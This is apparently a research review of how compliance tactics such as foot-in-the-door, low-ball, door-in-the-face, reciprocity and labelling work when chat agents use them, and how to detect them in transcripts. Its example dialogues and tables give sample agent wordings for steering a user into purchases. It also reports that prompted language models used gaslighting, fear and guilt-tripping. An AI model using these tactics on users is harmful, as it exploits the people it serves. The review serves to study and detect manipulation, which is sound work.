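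The effect of raising a request depends heavily on the size of the increase. In 1989, Wang and colleagues asked people for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society. When they asked for $1.50 first and then another 50 cents, 40.5% of people gave the full amount, compared with 26.3% when they asked for $2 straight away. Only 18.9% gave $2 when the first request was for $1, and 10.8% did when it was for 50 cents.

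Burger and Caputo found the same pattern across studies. In the five comparisons where the final cost was at least 50% above the first, 27.6% of people complied after a low-ball and 35.5% without one, a difference that could be chance. Excluding those comparisons leaves rates of about 60% with a low-ball and 32% without. So the tactic seems stronger than its average when the increase is modest, and useless or worse when it is large. People may see a large increase as a trick and resist it, or they may compare the new cost with the old one and find it too high. No one had tested either explanation directly.

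### Saying yes aloud, writing it down, accepting a label

In a low-ball experiment, people normally agree to a request aloud before the requester makes the terms worse. In two studies, Burger and Cornelius (2003) interrupted some people before they could answer the first request. These people agreed to the worse terms significantly less often than people who had said yes aloud. Among those who had said yes, compliance was 39.7% in one study and 77.6% in the other, compared with 15.7% and 42.0% in the control groups. Most of the interrupted people had presumably decided to agree, so a private decision appears to bind people less than a stated one.

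Written agreement can have a similar effect. In 1996 Delia Cioffi and Randy Garner asked college students to volunteer for an AIDS education project in local schools. Some volunteered by filling in a form saying they were willing, and others by leaving blank a form saying they were not. Similar numbers agreed in each group, but 49% of those who had filled in a form turned up, compared with 17% of those who had left one blank. A chat agent that asks users to type out a goal in their own words is therefore likely to get a firmer commitment than an app with a box already ticked. This helps someone who wants to stick to a running plan, but a company could also exploit it.

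Labelling means telling people what they are like so that they will live up to the description. It doesn't require them to agree to anything first. In a 1973 field experiment, Robert Kraut had a canvasser tell some people who gave to a charity that they were generous. When a second charity asked for money later, these people gave more than donors who had not been labelled, while people who had refused and been called uncharitable tended to give less. Chat agents could easily use labelling because they already compliment their users freely. Much of that praise is harmless, so to identify labelling as a tactic, an observer would have to find a later request that draws on the label.

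### Why an earlier yes carries over

Freedman and Fraser suspected that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as people who do that sort of thing. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea as self-perception theory, according to which people infer their own attitudes partly from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. The inference works only if nothing else explains the behaviour. Someone who is paid a dollar to sign a petition, for example, may conclude that they signed for the money rather than because they care about the cause.

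The theory can explain why the effect survives a two-week delay and a change of both topic and requester. It also predicts that refusing a request makes people less helpful afterwards. The telephone survey in *To comply or not comply* tested the effects of both agreeing and refusing. Compliance dropped after a refusal, as already described, and people who had first answered eight questions were more willing than the control group to take part in the second survey. Burger and Caldwell (2003) varied payment and labelling and interpreted the results as evidence for self-perception.

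Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Self‐Inference and the Foot‐in‐the‐Door Technique* explains that the theory implies people should comply more if the first request was larger, or if they carried it out instead of merely agreeing to it. Freedman and Fraser's first experiment gives some support to this, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no relation between effort and later compliance across studies. In 2009 the Polish psychologist Dariusz Dolinski argued that people receive several requests on an ordinary day and turn some of them down, so it is odd that one petition should still shape their self-image two weeks later.

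Another explanation is that people dislike being inconsistent, and some dislike it more than others. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom published a questionnaire measuring this preference for consistency in 1995, and found the foot-in-the-door effect mainly among people who scored high on it. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless and telephoned a few days later about a food drive. Signing made students more likely to help if they had a clear and stable idea of who they were. This result seems to fit the consistency explanation better than Bem's theory, since people with a vague idea of who they are ought to learn the most from their own behaviour.

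A small request may also work partly by getting people interested in its topic, but the tactic doesn't depend on that interest. In the billboard experiment, the effect still appeared when the second request concerned something else. *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* also found that it made no difference whether the two requests shared an issue. When they did, however, a persuasive message and a small request together had a cumulative effect.

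The last explanation is obligation to the requester, which fits the evidence on low-ball better than the evidence on foot-in-the-door. In two of their 1981 studies, Burger and Petty found that the low-ball effect shrank or vanished when a different person announced the worse terms. They also found that people were more willing to meet a second request if they had agreed to a first one and then had no chance to carry it out, as if they still owed the requester something. By contrast, foot-in-the-door worked with a new requester in the billboard experiment, and Chartrand and colleagues found that a new requester could even make it work where it otherwise failed. A textbook chapter, *14.3 Effects of Others' Requests*, allows for commitment both to the person asking and to a product or cause.

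Obligation is probably not the only cause of the low-ball effect. Burger and Caputo note that people may also feel committed to the action itself, or worry about looking insincere or stingy if they back out. The results from the interrupted participants don't distinguish between these three explanations, because saying yes aloud should strengthen all of them. The evidence for obligation is still the most specific, since commitment to the action doesn't obviously explain why a new requester should matter.

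### When the requester is a machine

If an earlier yes works through self-perception, who or what asked for it matters little. Someone who has finished three practice interviews can conclude they are serious about getting a job whether a friend, a chat agent or a workbook set the exercises. Obligation, however, has to be owed to someone. A user who thinks of the agent as a form to fill in has made it no promise and need not worry about its opinion, so a low-ball would have to rely on the user's commitment to the action itself.

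The Boston University students mentioned earlier kept a commitment to a computer almost as well as one to a person, which suggests that machines may be able to use commitment nearly as effectively as people. But the students could have felt bound to the computer or just to their own decision. Changing the agent after users agree but before they hear the new terms would help to separate these explanations. If compliance falls when "Alex" takes the booking and "Sam" reports the higher price, users probably felt some obligation to Alex. If it stays the same, they were more likely sticking to their own decision or treating both names as the same company.

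A handover between agents could therefore weaken a low-ball, even though it might rescue an immediate foot-in-the-door.

Agents that shop or book for people are the ones that could most easily use a low-ball. Suppose Maya gets her interview and asks an agent to find a train. The agent offers a return ticket for $80, she says yes, and the agent then tells her that a booking fee brings the total to $92. The increase is 15%, well inside the range where the tactic has worked on people. In one respect Maya is less exposed than the participants in the experiments, because the agent is supposed to be working for her and she may not feel that buying the ticket does it a favour. But she has handed over the search, and starting again would take time. A fair test would need a control group that goes through the same search but is told $92 from the start, so that reluctance to search again isn't mistaken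 for an effect of commitment.

An agent that reports a real price increase and asks again is behaving properly. But if its records show that the railway's system had already returned $92 when it first asked, Maya agreed to terms that were never available, and her yes fails the test of a real agreement. The transcript alone would look the same in both cases. Wording still matters when the increase is real. "The price is now $92. Do you still want it?" leaves the decision open, while "You've already said yes, so I'll just confirm at $92" uses her earlier agreement to settle it. If the agent pays the extra $12 without asking, it has made a purchase that Maya did not authorise, which is a different fault from low-balling.

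The table sets out the sequence an agent would have to produce for each tactic.

| Tactic | What the agent does, in order | Possible wording | Conditions it meets | Conditions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Gets the user to do something small; waits, or hands over to another agent; asks for something larger that serves the company | "Could you try one practice question?" Two days later: "Ready for the full interview course, for $40?" | The agent can set an easy first task, and can store the result and return later | Whether the tactic works for sales; whether an immediate second request from the same agent backfires |
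| Low-ball | Offers a purchase or booking on good terms; gets an explicit yes; reports worse terms before completing it; asks the user to confirm | "I've found a return for $80. Shall I book it?" After the yes: "With the booking fee it's $92. Shall I go ahead?" | The yes is explicit, the same agent makes both offers, and the increase is small | Whether the user feels any obligation to the agent; whether the agent had the higher price from the start |
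| Stated or written commitment | Asks the user to put a goal into words; stores it; quotes it when making a request that serves the company | "What are you aiming for this month?" Later: "You wrote that you'd do whatever it takes. The course is $40." | The statement is active and in the user's own words, and the agent can repeat it exactly | Whether a statement that only a machine has read counts as public; whether the goal really covers the purchase |
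| Labelling | Describes the user in flattering terms after some small act; later makes a request that fits the description | "You're someone who prepares properly." Later: "Most people who prepare properly take the course." | The agent can tie the label to something the user has just done | Whether users believe praise from an agent that praises everyone |

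## Experiments in which a machine makes the request

A chat agent can exploit favours and promises only if people apply social norms to software. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people routinely do. Their hypothesis, known as "computers are social actors", is that people respond to a computer's social cues, such as language, turn-taking or praise, much as they would to a person's, even though they know the machine has no feelings. Heyselaar explains in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) that Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves thought this response was automatic. They argued that only living things behaved socially for almost all of human evolution, so the brain has not had time to develop a separate response to machines. On this view, the response doesn't depend on believing that a computer is like a human, and experience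 with computers should not change it.

### Repaying a helpful computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, applied the hypothesis to favours. They gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, the person could help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen, and could stop at any time. Half the people did both tasks on the same computer, and the other half moved to an identical machine for the second task.

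Among people who had received good help, those who stayed with the helpful computer made 11.0 colour comparisons on average, and those who moved to an identical one made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds against 60) and got more comparisons right. Using an identical machine controls for the effect of a good mood, as the experimenter's Coke did in Regan's experiment. Fogg and Nass also found signs of retaliation. People who had received poor help made more mistakes if they stayed with the same computer than if they moved.

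Their advice to designers applies to Maya's case. They suggested that software might benefit from reciprocity without doing any extra work, just by describing its existing work in the right way. An assistant that writes "I've put a lot of work into this tonight" is doing what they suggested.

The experiment is small, with 38 people in the main comparison, and its statistics are hard to interpret. One t-value, 6.83 with 36 degrees of freedom, would correspond to a p-value far below the reported 1% level. The outcome was less than a minute of extra effort, and no participant had to accept or refuse a purchase.

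Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated parts of a related experiment by Fogg in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*. Students imagined they had survived a plane crash in the desert and ranked the salvaged items by importance, with a computer that offered either relevant or useless information. The computer then asked them to rank colours by brightness, as many times as they liked. Among the 54 students in the analysis, the number of colour rankings they did was not significantly related to how helpful the computer had been.

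This is weak evidence against reciprocity. The students did 10.9 rankings on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5, so the two groups would have had to differ by about six rankings for a significant result. Fogg and Nass found a difference of only five comparisons. Gerritsen and colleagues also left out the seven students who did by far the most rankings, which could have hidden an effect if most of them had worked with the helpful computer.

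Researchers have also studied reciprocity towards machines with games played for money or tokens. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, people repaid kind treatment from a machine as readily as from a person if a human would receive the machine's earnings. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, people were much less willing to give tokens to bots than to other participants, with an odds ratio of 0.16. At that ratio, if half of people would give to a person, about 14% would give to a bot. The difference was smaller when someone who might later help the giver could see the gift.

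Neither experiment had a machine ask for anything, but both bear on whom users think they are repaying. A chat agent earns money for a company, so some users may feel they owe something to the people behind it, while others may see only a bot. An agent that offers an obvious inducement may also do worse than one that offers nothing. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which a robot asked people for a small favour during a game of rock-paper-scissors and offered some of them extra money for it. The people offered this bribe gave the robot less help with a later task.

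### Does the effect depend on novelty?

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis concerns politeness. In the 1994 study, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. People then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if people were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Each group had only ten people.

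Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations, which excludes an effect near the size of the original. Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. A desktop computer that talked about its own performance was strange in the early 1990s but is ordinary now.

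The novelty explanation is plausible, but it could fit almost any pattern of results unless researchers measure novelty separately. For example, Heyselaar counts robots as novel in a 2016 study that found a social response and as familiar in a 2021 study that did not. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume that computers share data over a network, which could have made participants polite on both machines. The replication tested politeness, not whether people still repay a helpful computer. A large repeat of Fogg and Nass's experiment could test that.

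Later papers have defended or revised the hypothesis. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for language models because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers. The first reason is getting weaker as chat agents become everyday tools. The second is a better reason to expect an effect, but it does not demonstrate one. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people gradually learn habits specific to media agents, instead of applying those they use with humans. If that is right, experienced users might thank a chat agent without feeling any need to reciprocate, and results from 1997 would be a poor guide to how they respond now.

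### Confiding in a machine that confides first

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether computers could get consumers to reveal intimate information. In an example given in *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026), the computer told the user that it could run at up to 266 MHz, but that it was rarely used to its full potential because most people never needed such speed. It then asked about the user's biggest disappointment in life. People revealed more when such statements came before the questions than when they saw the questions alone. The order of the questions also mattered, and Moon argued for starting with easy ones. A second experiment provided evidence that exchanging intimate information can affect how consumers behave in later interactions.

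When a computer discloses something before asking a personal question, people may answer because they feel they owe it a disclosure in return. But the computer's statement also shows them what kind of answer would fit and makes the question less abrupt. Themistocleous and colleagues varied the content of the statement, which helps to separate these explanations. They put 18 personal questions to 1,276 people in the UK on behalf of a fictional data company. Before asking how often people travelled, for instance, in one version they explained that the company would use the answer to send travel offers, and in another they mentioned that it operated in 17 countries. People answered 93.3% of the questions that came with an explanation, 90.9% of those with an unrelated fact, and 92.0% of those with neither.

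Giving people unrelated facts in return for their answers did not help. Explaining how a company would use their data helped slightly, but such an explanation gives people a reason to answer, so its effect is poor evidence of reciprocity. These were web questionnaires with no chat agent, and people answered nearly every question anyway, which left little room for any statement to help.

Experiments with conversational agents give more support for reciprocity. Park, Lee and Yoon found in a Korean experiment that people disclosed more intimate things to an agent that had disclosed intimate things itself, but liked and trusted the agent less as its disclosures became more intimate. Among humans, confiding and liking usually increase together, so this result suggests that people were following a norm or copying the agent's example. It also suggests that an agent's intimate disclosures could work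 against a company that wants users to come back.

Two further studies concern information that websites want for business reasons. Adam and Klumpe (2019) found that users disclosed more to a platform that gave information about itself, and that this effect was stronger when the requests came in a conversation rather than a static form. Adam and Benlian (2023), in *From web forms to chatbots*, tried to get users' email addresses in a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182. A conversational style and information meant to trigger reciprocity increased disclosure both separately and jointly. This evidence is among the most relevant to chat agents because email addresses have commercial value and one of the experiments took place in the field. However, useful information can also persuade people that a service is worth signing up for. To isolate reciprocity, a study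 would have to give everyone the same information and vary who appeared to have provided it, as Fogg and Nass did by switching computers.

### A service chatbot that asks twice

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, ran a randomised test of the foot-in-the-door technique. Participants recruited through Facebook groups played customers of an online bank and asked its chatbot whether they could use their debit card in the United States. The chatbot answered, then asked whether they would fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. Immediately before that request, half the participants received a smaller one, to rate the chatbot from one to five stars.

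The researchers also varied the wording. In the human-like version, the chatbot called itself Alex, spoke in the first person, greeted people, asked how they were and responded to what they said. This gave four groups, and the table shows how many people in each agreed to complete the questionnaire.

| Chatbot's wording | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
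| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

The small request, for a star rating, raised agreement by 14 percentage points with plain wording and by 11 with human-like wording. Both the small request and the human-like wording had statistically significant effects. Adam and colleagues write that people were more than twice as likely to agree after the small request, but that claim treats an odds ratio of 2.5 as a ratio of probabilities. With plain wording, the agreement rate rose by about a fifth in relative terms.

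The main problem is that the researchers excluded 22 people who refused to give a star rating, and only people who received the small request could be excluded this way. Leaving out these less willing people makes the tactic look more effective. Freedman and Fraser avoided this bias in their billboard experiment.

Because the analysis excludes 22 people from the foot-in-the-door half of the experiment, the published rates can't establish that asking for a rating first raises compliance overall. If the two halves were about equal in size before the exclusions, about 66 people remained in the foot-in-the-door half, and about 57 of them agreed to the questionnaire. If all 22 excluded people had refused it, the rate would be 57 out of 88, or 65%, compared with about 74% in the half that received only the large request. The tactic would have had no effect if about 8 of the 22 had agreed, and a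 positive effect if more had.

The researchers also removed 97 of the 308 people who started because they failed a check on whether they had noticed the chatbot's name or small talk, or the repeated request. The final sample was 153. The result is promising but conflicts with the human evidence in one respect. Chartrand and colleagues found that an immediate second request from the same person lowered compliance, but this chatbot made its second request immediately and compliance apparently did not fall. Perhaps the two requests felt like parts of one feedback form, or the exclusions may have hidden a drop.

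### What the human-like wording did

Adam and colleagues propose that human-like wording works by increasing social presence, the sense of human contact in a conversation. In their mediation analysis, the wording raised social presence, and social presence predicted agreement. The indirect effect was 0.65 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.29. The direct effect of the wording was no longer significant.

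This fits the hypothesis that people treat computers as social actors, but it doesn't prove that the wording made people more likely to help by increasing social presence. The researchers randomly assigned only the wording. People reported social presence in a questionnaire after deciding whether to help, so those who had just agreed may have described the chatbot more warmly to match their decision. The requests also differed in purpose, since Alex asked for feedback to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for feedback to improve the interaction in general. Some people may have found it more natural to help Alex than to help improve an interaction.

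Adam and colleagues expected foot-in-the-door to work better when social presence was high, because people would want to look consistent to somebody, but they found no significant interaction. They conclude that the tactic works through the user's desire for self-consistency, which would mean that even a chatbot with no personality could use it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the data don't fully support it. Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting a main effect, and 84% of the human-like group agreed to the large request without a smaller one first, which left little room for the tactic to increase agreement.

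The experiment also measured only whether people agreed to fill out the questionnaire. The conversation ended after they chose, so it did not show whether they would have spent seven minutes on it. The request was also mild, since a bank gains little from one customer's feedback. Maya would have more reason to refuse an agent selling her a $40 course.

### Growing requests for personal data

Evidence that machines can use the foot-in-the-door tactic also comes from robots and websites. Büttner and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Lee and Liang found a strong effect when a robot used the tactic, regardless of the robot's credibility or performance. *Tell me more, tell me more* (Fleming, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 4.9% of a website's visitors donated if they were first asked to sign a petition, compared with 1.6% of visitors who saw no petition. The donation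 rate roughly tripled, but the increase amounts to about three extra donors per hundred visitors.

Fleming and colleagues argue that digital platforms use the same tactic to collect personal data. A social network asks for a few details when someone joins and later prompts them to fill in their school or workplace. Each answer makes the next, more private one easier to give. People say they care about privacy but give their data away, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. The tactic could help explain this if repeated requests change what people do without changing what they think.

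Two experiments support the argument, though neither tests it directly. In the first, 27 people answered 67 personal questions and then decided how many of the answers to sell, from the least intrusive to the most. Each sale improved their chance of winning £5, and they believed the researchers would publish the answers online for two weeks. When the researchers repeated the offer later in the session, the average number of answers sold rose from 38.7 to 43.0. In the second, 132 students made hypothetical sales. The average rose from 25.3 to 27.8, and the students' concern about privacy did not fall.

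Fleming and colleagues made the same request twice instead of following a small request with a larger one, and they had no control group that received a single request. People might have sold more the second time because they had become used to the questions, or because they wanted another chance at the prize. In the second experiment, 104 of the 132 students did not change their answer, 18 sold more and 10 sold less. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the higher average came from large increases among a few people.

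Themistocleous and colleagues came closer to testing the argument by varying the order of their questions. People answered 93.9% of them when the least invasive came first, 91.4% in random order and 89.8% when the most invasive came first. Starting gently seems to help, but only by 2.5 percentage points over a random order. Commitment is only one possible explanation, since people may also be put off answering other questions when a company opens by asking about their sexual history.

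An agent that learns about its users over months could spread this sequence over a much longer period than a questionnaire can. The experiments here cover a single session or a few days, so it is unknown whether this would strengthen the effect.

### A robot that makes a concession

Büttner and colleagues tested the door-in-the-face technique with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. Two experimenters invited passers-by to talk to the robot and then moved away. The robot asked 53 people to help international students for two hours a week over two years. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. It asked the other 49 people only to help at the single event.

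The first request was supposed to be too large to accept, but 13 of the 53 people accepted it. Nine of the remaining 40 agreed to the single event. So 41.5% of people who heard the large request first agreed to one of the requests, compared with 51.0% of those who heard only the small request. The difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about −29 to +10 percentage points.

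Earlier experiments left out the people who accepted the large request. Büttner and colleagues rightly reject doing so here, because it would remove the most willing quarter of the group and produce what looks like a strong reverse effect (22.5% against 51.0%). The chatbot experiment had the opposite problem, because its exclusions removed the least willing people.

The experiment did not find the effect, but its conditions were poor for finding it. Some passers-by said afterwards that they had answered yes or no arbitrarily to test the robot's speech recognition, and that they felt no obligation to keep any promise to it. People who meet a robot at a university stand have less reason to take it seriously than people who depend on an agent for their work. The experimenters had also introduced the robot, so some people may have treated the university as the real requester.

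### Making a small gift acceptable

Door-in-the-face may depend partly on guilt, which raises the question of whether software can make people feel guilty. *Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising* (2024) offers some evidence. It tested legitimising paltry favours, in which the requester says that even a tiny contribution would help, making it hard for people to refuse on the ground that they can't afford much. Each of the 609 participants encountered one of six versions of a fundraising chatbot. The versions varied in whether the chatbot had a human image, a robot image or no image, and in whether it said that small gifts would help.

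People who received the line were more willing to donate. Guilt, concern for self-image and a belief that the requester needed the money each mediated the effect. The technique doesn't appeal to reciprocity or commitment, because the chatbot hasn't given people anything and they haven't made a promise. But the result suggests that a chatbot's message can make refusing uncomfortable. The result doesn't show whether people felt guilty towards the chatbot or towards those the charity helps, and an agent selling a course would have no such cause to mention. The study also measured only willingness to donate, in an online survey. The effect on actual donations might be smaller, as it is for door-in-the-face requests between people.

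### From scripts to language models

The service chatbot could interpret what people typed, but its requests followed a script. The robot's dialogue was also fixed, and the researchers assigned the fundraising chatbot's messages in advance. These experiments show how people respond to tactics that a human designer chose. They did not test an agent built on a language model that chooses for itself when to mention a favour, or that quotes a user's own words back to them a week later.

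Such an agent could be more effective than a script because it can do people valuable favours and choose when to ask for something. It could also be less effective, because someone who talks to an agent every day may learn to ignore its thanks and compliments, and a clumsy appeal may look like a sales trick.

### How far each tactic is established

The table gives a judgement only of how susceptible people are to each tactic. A weak entry means that the effect is uncertain, not that people are immune.

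| Tactic | Main evidence with machines | How far susceptibility is established |
|---|---|---|
| Favour, then request | Fogg and Nass found more help for a helpful computer; Gerritsen and colleagues found no effect in a weak test | Moderately for small amounts of effort; not for purchases |
| Reciprocal self-disclosure | Moon, Park and colleagues and Adam and Benlian found more disclosure; unrelated facts did not help in the study by Themistocleous and colleagues | The best supported for chat agents, though reciprocity may not be the whole cause |
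| Door-in-the-face | Büttner and colleagues found no benefit from a robot's concession | Not established |
| Foot-in-the-door | Adam and colleagues found higher agreement, with exclusions that favour the tactic; robot and website studies point the same way | Probable for mild requests; size unknown |
| Stated commitment | The Boston University experiment described earlier | Suggestive; it is unclear what the students felt bound to |
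| Low-ball and labelling | None of these experiments tested either tactic | Unknown for machines, despite a sizeable low-ball effect between people |

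## Recognising the tactics in a transcript

An agent built on a language model has no script that shows where a tactic occurs. Measuring its propensity to use these tactics therefore requires finding them in its transcripts, usually by giving each message or sentence a label from a fixed list. This works well enough for threats and insults but badly for reciprocity and commitment, because a favour is a tactic only if a request follows it, and a cheap offer is a concession only if a more expensive one came first.

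### Six turns, read alone and together

Suppose Maya's assistant has just finished her application letter. The table shows how a coder would see each of the next six turns, first alone and then as part of the conversation.

| Turn | What happens | Read alone | Read with the other turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adds a rewritten CV that Maya did not ask for, and asks whether she is serious about the job | Help and a question | An unrequested favour and an invitation to commit herself |
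| 2 | Maya thanks the agent and writes that she is very serious | Thanks and an answer | A commitment in her own words |
| 3 | The agent offers a year of career coaching for $600 | A sales offer | Possibly the large request in a door-in-the-face |
| 4 | Maya writes that she can't afford it | A refusal | The refusal that a door-in-the-face needs |
| 5 | The agent says it understands and offers the $40 interview course, "since you're so serious about this one" | A cheaper offer with a friendly remark | A concession, and an appeal to what she said in turn 2 |
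| 6 | Maya buys the course | A purchase | Compliance, though the transcript can't show what caused it |

Nothing in the third column would worry anyone. A coder can't label turn 3 correctly when it happens, because it is part of a door-in-the-face only if Maya turns down the coaching. Only turn 5 refers to an earlier turn, and someone who hadn't read turn 2 couldn't tell whether Maya had really said she was serious.

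A coder can identify the tactics in two passes. In the first, the coder marks the events in each turn, such as favours, statements of commitment, requests, refusals and changes of terms, and notes whom each request serves. In the second, the coder looks for events that together form a tactic, such as the offer, refusal and cheaper offer in turns 3 to 5, and records the turn numbers so that others can check the judgement. Comparing every agent message with every other would take much longer, since a conversation with ten agent messages has 45 pairs. None of the datasets below uses this full procedure, but it follows fairly directly from how the tactics are defined.

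The CV is the hardest part to code, because the agent never mentions it again. Regan's confederate never mentioned the Coke either, so ignoring the CV could mean missing a favour that influenced Maya. But if coders flagged every unrequested favour that came before a request, they would flag almost any helpful shopping assistant. It seems best to count explicit appeals separately from favours that nobody mentions again, and to use experiments to test whether the unmentioned ones change what people buy.

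The coder also can't tell from these six turns whether the company really sells the $600 package. If Maya had said she was serious a week earlier, the coder would need that conversation too.

### A foot-in-the-door label without the second request

PersuasionForGood, the best-known dataset with a label for one of these tactics, contains conversations between people. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) built it for *Persuasion for Good* by pairing workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asking one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations and, in 300 of them, labelled each of the persuader's sentences with one of ten strategies or as no strategy. Foot-in-the-door accounts for 134 of the 4,313 labelled sentences, or 3.1%.

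The label's definition describes the usual sequence of two requests, but the example sentences don't fit it. One is "even a small help is a lot", and another is that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month. Neither contains a second request, and both look more like the legitimising of paltry favours described earlier. Asking someone to donate more has a separate label, which Wang and colleagues do not count as a strategy. So the 134 sentences are probably better read as remarks about small gifts. A researcher could find real foot-in-the-door sequences by looking for a donation request, an agreement and then a request for more.

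The agreement between coders looks good but rests on little evidence. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was above 0.70 for every label. But the four coders reached this level on five conversations, which at the average length would contain about 70 persuader sentences and only about two examples of foot-in-the-door.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier, which labelled 74.8% of sentences correctly. Labelling every sentence "no strategy" would have been correct 40% of the time. The classifier's macro F1 score was lower, at 59.6%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of true items that are found), and macro F1 weights rare and common labels equally. The classifier sometimes confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeal, as in "Even five cents can help save children's life."

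If the foot-in-the-door label captured a sequence, earlier messages should help a classifier recognise it, but adding the other person's previous message raised overall accuracy only from 74.3% to 74.4%. In *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020) built a model that could also learn which strategies tend to follow which, and it did no better than simpler models. They suggest that persuaders do not follow strict rules about order. That may be true, but the labels could also be part of the reason. When coders attach foot-in-the-door to single sentences about small gifts, a model has little order to learn.

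The label also had almost no relationship with donations. In an analysis of 252 people, its coefficient was 0.06 on the log-odds scale and not statistically significant. Foot-in-the-door seemed to work better on people who make decisions intuitively, but that was the only significant result among 20 tests involving decision style, and chance alone would produce about one. The dataset is more useful as a warning about turn 6 of Maya's conversation. Of 236 people who agreed to donate while chatting, 88 then gave nothing, so coders who count each yes in a transcript will overestimate compliance.

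### The same conversations with new labels

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three open-weight language models relabel all 1,017 conversations. Their list of 41 strategies includes reciprocity, commitment and consistency, and foot-in-the-door. The models labelled whole messages and saw up to five earlier turns as context.

Their main model found 41 foot-in-the-door messages that the other person answered directly. Wang and colleagues had found 134 foot-in-the-door sentences in less than a third of the conversations, about eleven times as many per conversation. Labelling messages instead of sentences explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The two projects seem to have defined foot-in-the-door differently.

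People donated in 72.2% of the 72 conversations that contained reciprocity and in 52.2% of the others. For commitment and consistency, the figures were 63.5% and 51.2%. These differences don't establish that the tactics led people to donate, because Petrova and colleagues warn that persuaders may use both after someone has shown willingness. Their example of reciprocity begins "That's great! Every bit helps" and goes on to offer to match the donation, so the other person had apparently agreed already. When the researchers adjusted for how positive and interested people sounded, reciprocity still predicted donations but commitment no longer did. This adjustment can't settle whether the tactics work either, because people's mood during the conversation is partly a result of what the persuader says.

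It is also debatable whether an offer to match a donation is reciprocity. Wang and colleagues use "I will match your donation" to illustrate self-modelling, which means setting an example for the other person to follow.

The three models chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of messages. One model found guilt induction in 104 conversations and the other two found it in 35 and 36, but all three found it in only 16. An expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels from the main model, but might have chosen different labels without seeing the existing ones first.

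### Reciprocity pressure in generated conversations

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots rather than human persuaders. Its dataset has eight labels, one for manipulation in general and seven for specific tactics from Noggle's encyclopedia entry on manipulation. One of the seven is reciprocity pressure, defined as doing someone a small favour before making a request so that they feel obliged to comply. The other six are guilt-tripping, peer pressure, gaslighting, emotional blackmail, fear enhancement and negging, which means making people feel bad about themselves in a way that complying seems to fix. None of the labels covers commitment.

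GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B wrote both sides of each conversation from a prompt that set the scenario, the chatbot's goal and often the tactic. Of 450 conversations with a prescribed tactic, 64 (14%) were meant to contain reciprocity pressure. The researchers set this number in advance, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would use the tactic without being told to.

The more informative conversations are the 144 in which the prompt asked the chatbot only to be persuasive. Human annotators judged 75% of these manipulative, compared with 10% when the prompt asked the chatbot to be helpful. The most common tactics were gaslighting (56%), fear enhancement (27%) and guilt-tripping (26%), so these 2024 models evidently relied less on reciprocity pressure than on these three. But a model that writes both sides of a conversation may not behave as it would with a real customer.

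Annotators rated whole conversations, so they could see a favour and a later request together. But their ratings don't record where either occurred, so nobody can check which favour an annotator had in mind. To measure agreement, three people rated each of 100 conversations. For reciprocity pressure, alpha was only 0.29, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.74. Agreement that a rare tactic is absent raises alpha only slightly, but it raises AC1 more. The gap therefore suggests that annotators mostly agreed on which conversations had no reciprocity pressure, but agreed much less on which ones did.

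Automatic detectors were also poor at recognising reciprocity pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.44, so for every 100 conversations that contained the tactic, it would find 44 and wrongly flag about 28 others. A small classifier trained on the dataset would find only 21. Both systems had their lowest recall on this tactic, even though Gemini found 96% of the conversations that people considered manipulative in general.

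A likely reason is that favours look harmless. Contro and colleagues note that annotators saw fewer other tactics in conversations written to contain reciprocity pressure, so a detector had fewer threats or insults to detect. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to connect the favour with the request. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where the tactic is probably much rarer than in a dataset built to contain it.

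### Rating how firmly users commit themselves

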